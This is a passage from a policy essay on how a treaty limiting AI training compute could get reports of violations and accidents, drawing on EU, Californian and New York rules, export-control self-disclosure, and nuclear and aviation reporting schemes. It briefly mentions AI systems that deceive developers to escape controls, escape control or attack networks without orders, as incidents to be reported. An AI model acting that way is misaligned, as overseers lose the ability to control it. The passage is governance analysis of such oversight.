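The EU's notification rule comes closest to the report that a compute limit would need. It has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until August 2026. The developer estimates its own training compute. The AI Office can then demand documents and access to the model, which is more than any body could do under the Miotti–Wasil draft. But at the speed in the earlier examples, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, so a developer that started such a run as soon as it planned it could finish training and still notify within the two-week deadline.

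SB 53, the California act with the whistleblower rules described earlier, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The reports are exempt from public records requests. California's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries, but the first is not due until 2027, so there is no official count yet of what developers have filed. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report an incident, but must first find out about the incident some other way.

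New York's law will bring a shorter deadline and higher fines for repeat offenders, but a $3 million fine is small for the companies it covers. By the formula above, a company that thought it had a 10 percent chance of being caught would pay at most $300,000 to avoid the risk of that fine. A public scandal over an accident would cost it far more, so its reputation is likely to matter more than the fine. Concern for its reputation could lead the company to either report an incident or hide it, because reporting risks a scandal now and hiding risks a worse one later.

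The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the G7's framework for reporting on AI safety practices. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published answers to its questionnaire in April 2025, in the first round. The OECD does not audit the answers, and participants can describe their safety practices without mentioning any failures. A Biden-era executive order that required developers to report very large training runs was stronger, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

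None of these schemes would do much to expose a state-backed violator. The EU's act excludes purely military systems, and the American laws apply to companies. A company making a forbidden model for its own government could report the training run to that government and still keep it secret from everyone else.

### Confessing to the export regulator

American export controls offer better evidence of whether companies will report actual breaches. A company that reports its own violation to BIS, the US export office, can expect a much lower penalty. Since 2023, BIS has also treated deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. Both policies widen the difference between the penalty for a violation the company reports and the penalty for one it is caught hiding, much as Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

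Sometimes a company that reports its own violation avoids any penalty. MilliporeSigma, an American laboratory supplier, told the Justice Department that a salesperson had helped a customer send biochemicals to China under false papers. In 2024 the department declined to prosecute the company, while the salesperson and the customer pleaded guilty. The company had made little from the sales and had a strong incentive to blame an employee.

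Outsiders' findings can prompt a company to report a possible violation, as a case involving AI chips shows. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. When TSMC learned of this, it told the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese customer it suspected. Reuters reported the following April that TSMC might still have to pay $1 billion or more. A treaty could use the same pressure, because anyone who buys a chip can examine it, and a manufacturer that expects this has a reason to come forward first. Developers of secret models would not face this pressure, because outsiders cannot buy and examine those models.

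TSMC also needs American technology and customers, so the US government can do it serious harm. A laboratory on an army base has no export business to protect and would gain nothing from a reduced BIS fine.

### Reporting accidents across borders

Governments may be more willing to report accidents than violations. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. The United States, which opposed any global regulator, wanted cooperation to focus on sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). That objection might not apply to an incident system, since countries could exchange warnings without letting anyone regulate them.

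The United States and China took a small step in this direction the same month. After Trump and Xi met at the White House, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel lets one government warn the other that, for example, an AI system is attacking networks without orders. It does not by itself require either government to report incidents or provide a way to verify the reports.

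It also depends on someone answering the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A government that fears it will be blamed for an AI accident might also refuse a call, particularly in the first few hours, when it does not know what happened.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a more formal model. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to promptly report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The negotiators could move quickly because other countries can easily detect a large release of radiation, so a country gains little by hiding one. Other countries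 might also notice an AI system that attacked their computers, but they might not notice one that escaped its developer's control without causing damage abroad.

A compute limit makes incident reporting harder. A developer with a legal model can report an accident and keep working, but a developer with a forbidden one would also be admitting that it broke the limit. American aviation partly addresses this kind of problem by letting pilots who report a safety problem to a confidential NASA programme within ten days usually avoid penalties for an accidental breach of the rules. The protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes.

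An AI treaty could likewise promise not to use an incident report as evidence in a referral. That would bring in more warnings, but a violator that expected to be exposed could file a report first to protect itself. Limiting the promise to accidental breaches, as the aviation rule does, would encourage companies that had miscounted their FLOP to report it, but governments that had deliberately hidden a project would have no protection and would probably stay silent. Giving up the chance to punish someone might be worthwhile in exchange for a warning about a model that is out of control.

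### Help or punishment?

In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. When governments fail to comply, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack money or administrative ability, or change takes time. The two scholars favored clearer rules, open reporting and practical help over sanctions, which they considered expensive and rarely used.

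George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties have good compliance records because they ask for little. A country that planned to build 21 missiles gives up little under a limit of 20, but a great deal under a limit of zero. They called an agreement "deep" when it moves countries far from what they would otherwise have done. The deeper the agreement, the more a country can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment has to be.

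The reporting record supports parts of both arguments. Russia could not stop making CFCs on time, and money helped it stop. But its donors could withhold that money, and members also restricted its exports. Victor found the same mixture of help and pressure in the treaty's dealings with poorer countries, where the committee's questions had more effect when funding depended on the answers. He also found that some countries resisted a stronger procedure because the treaty's limits were strict and they were unsure they could meet them. Negotiators of a compute limit should expect the same reaction.

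Ambiguity would cause some breaches of a compute limit. A company might honestly count FLOP differently from a regulator, or fail to include later fine-tuning. Some governments would struggle to find every large cluster on their territory. In these cases, shared counting software, technical advice and a grace period would help more than referral to the Security Council. Leniency would also make companies and governments more willing to ask for help.

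Incapacity cannot explain a secret state project, though, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and skill, and a government can comply by not doing it. Both drafts also set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which dozens of models had already passed by 2025, so the leading AI countries would have to give up something they already do and value highly. That makes the agreement about as deep as any that Downs and his co-authors had in mind, and their argument fits the state-backed case much better.

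A treaty could use both approaches if it separated the two kinds of breach early. It might first give the accused a short deadline, perhaps a few days given how fast a training run can finish, to explain itself, pause the chips and accept help. A confused company or an overstretched government would have good reason to accept. Refusal would give other countries better grounds for suspicion, but without inspectors they would have to take the word of any party that accepted.
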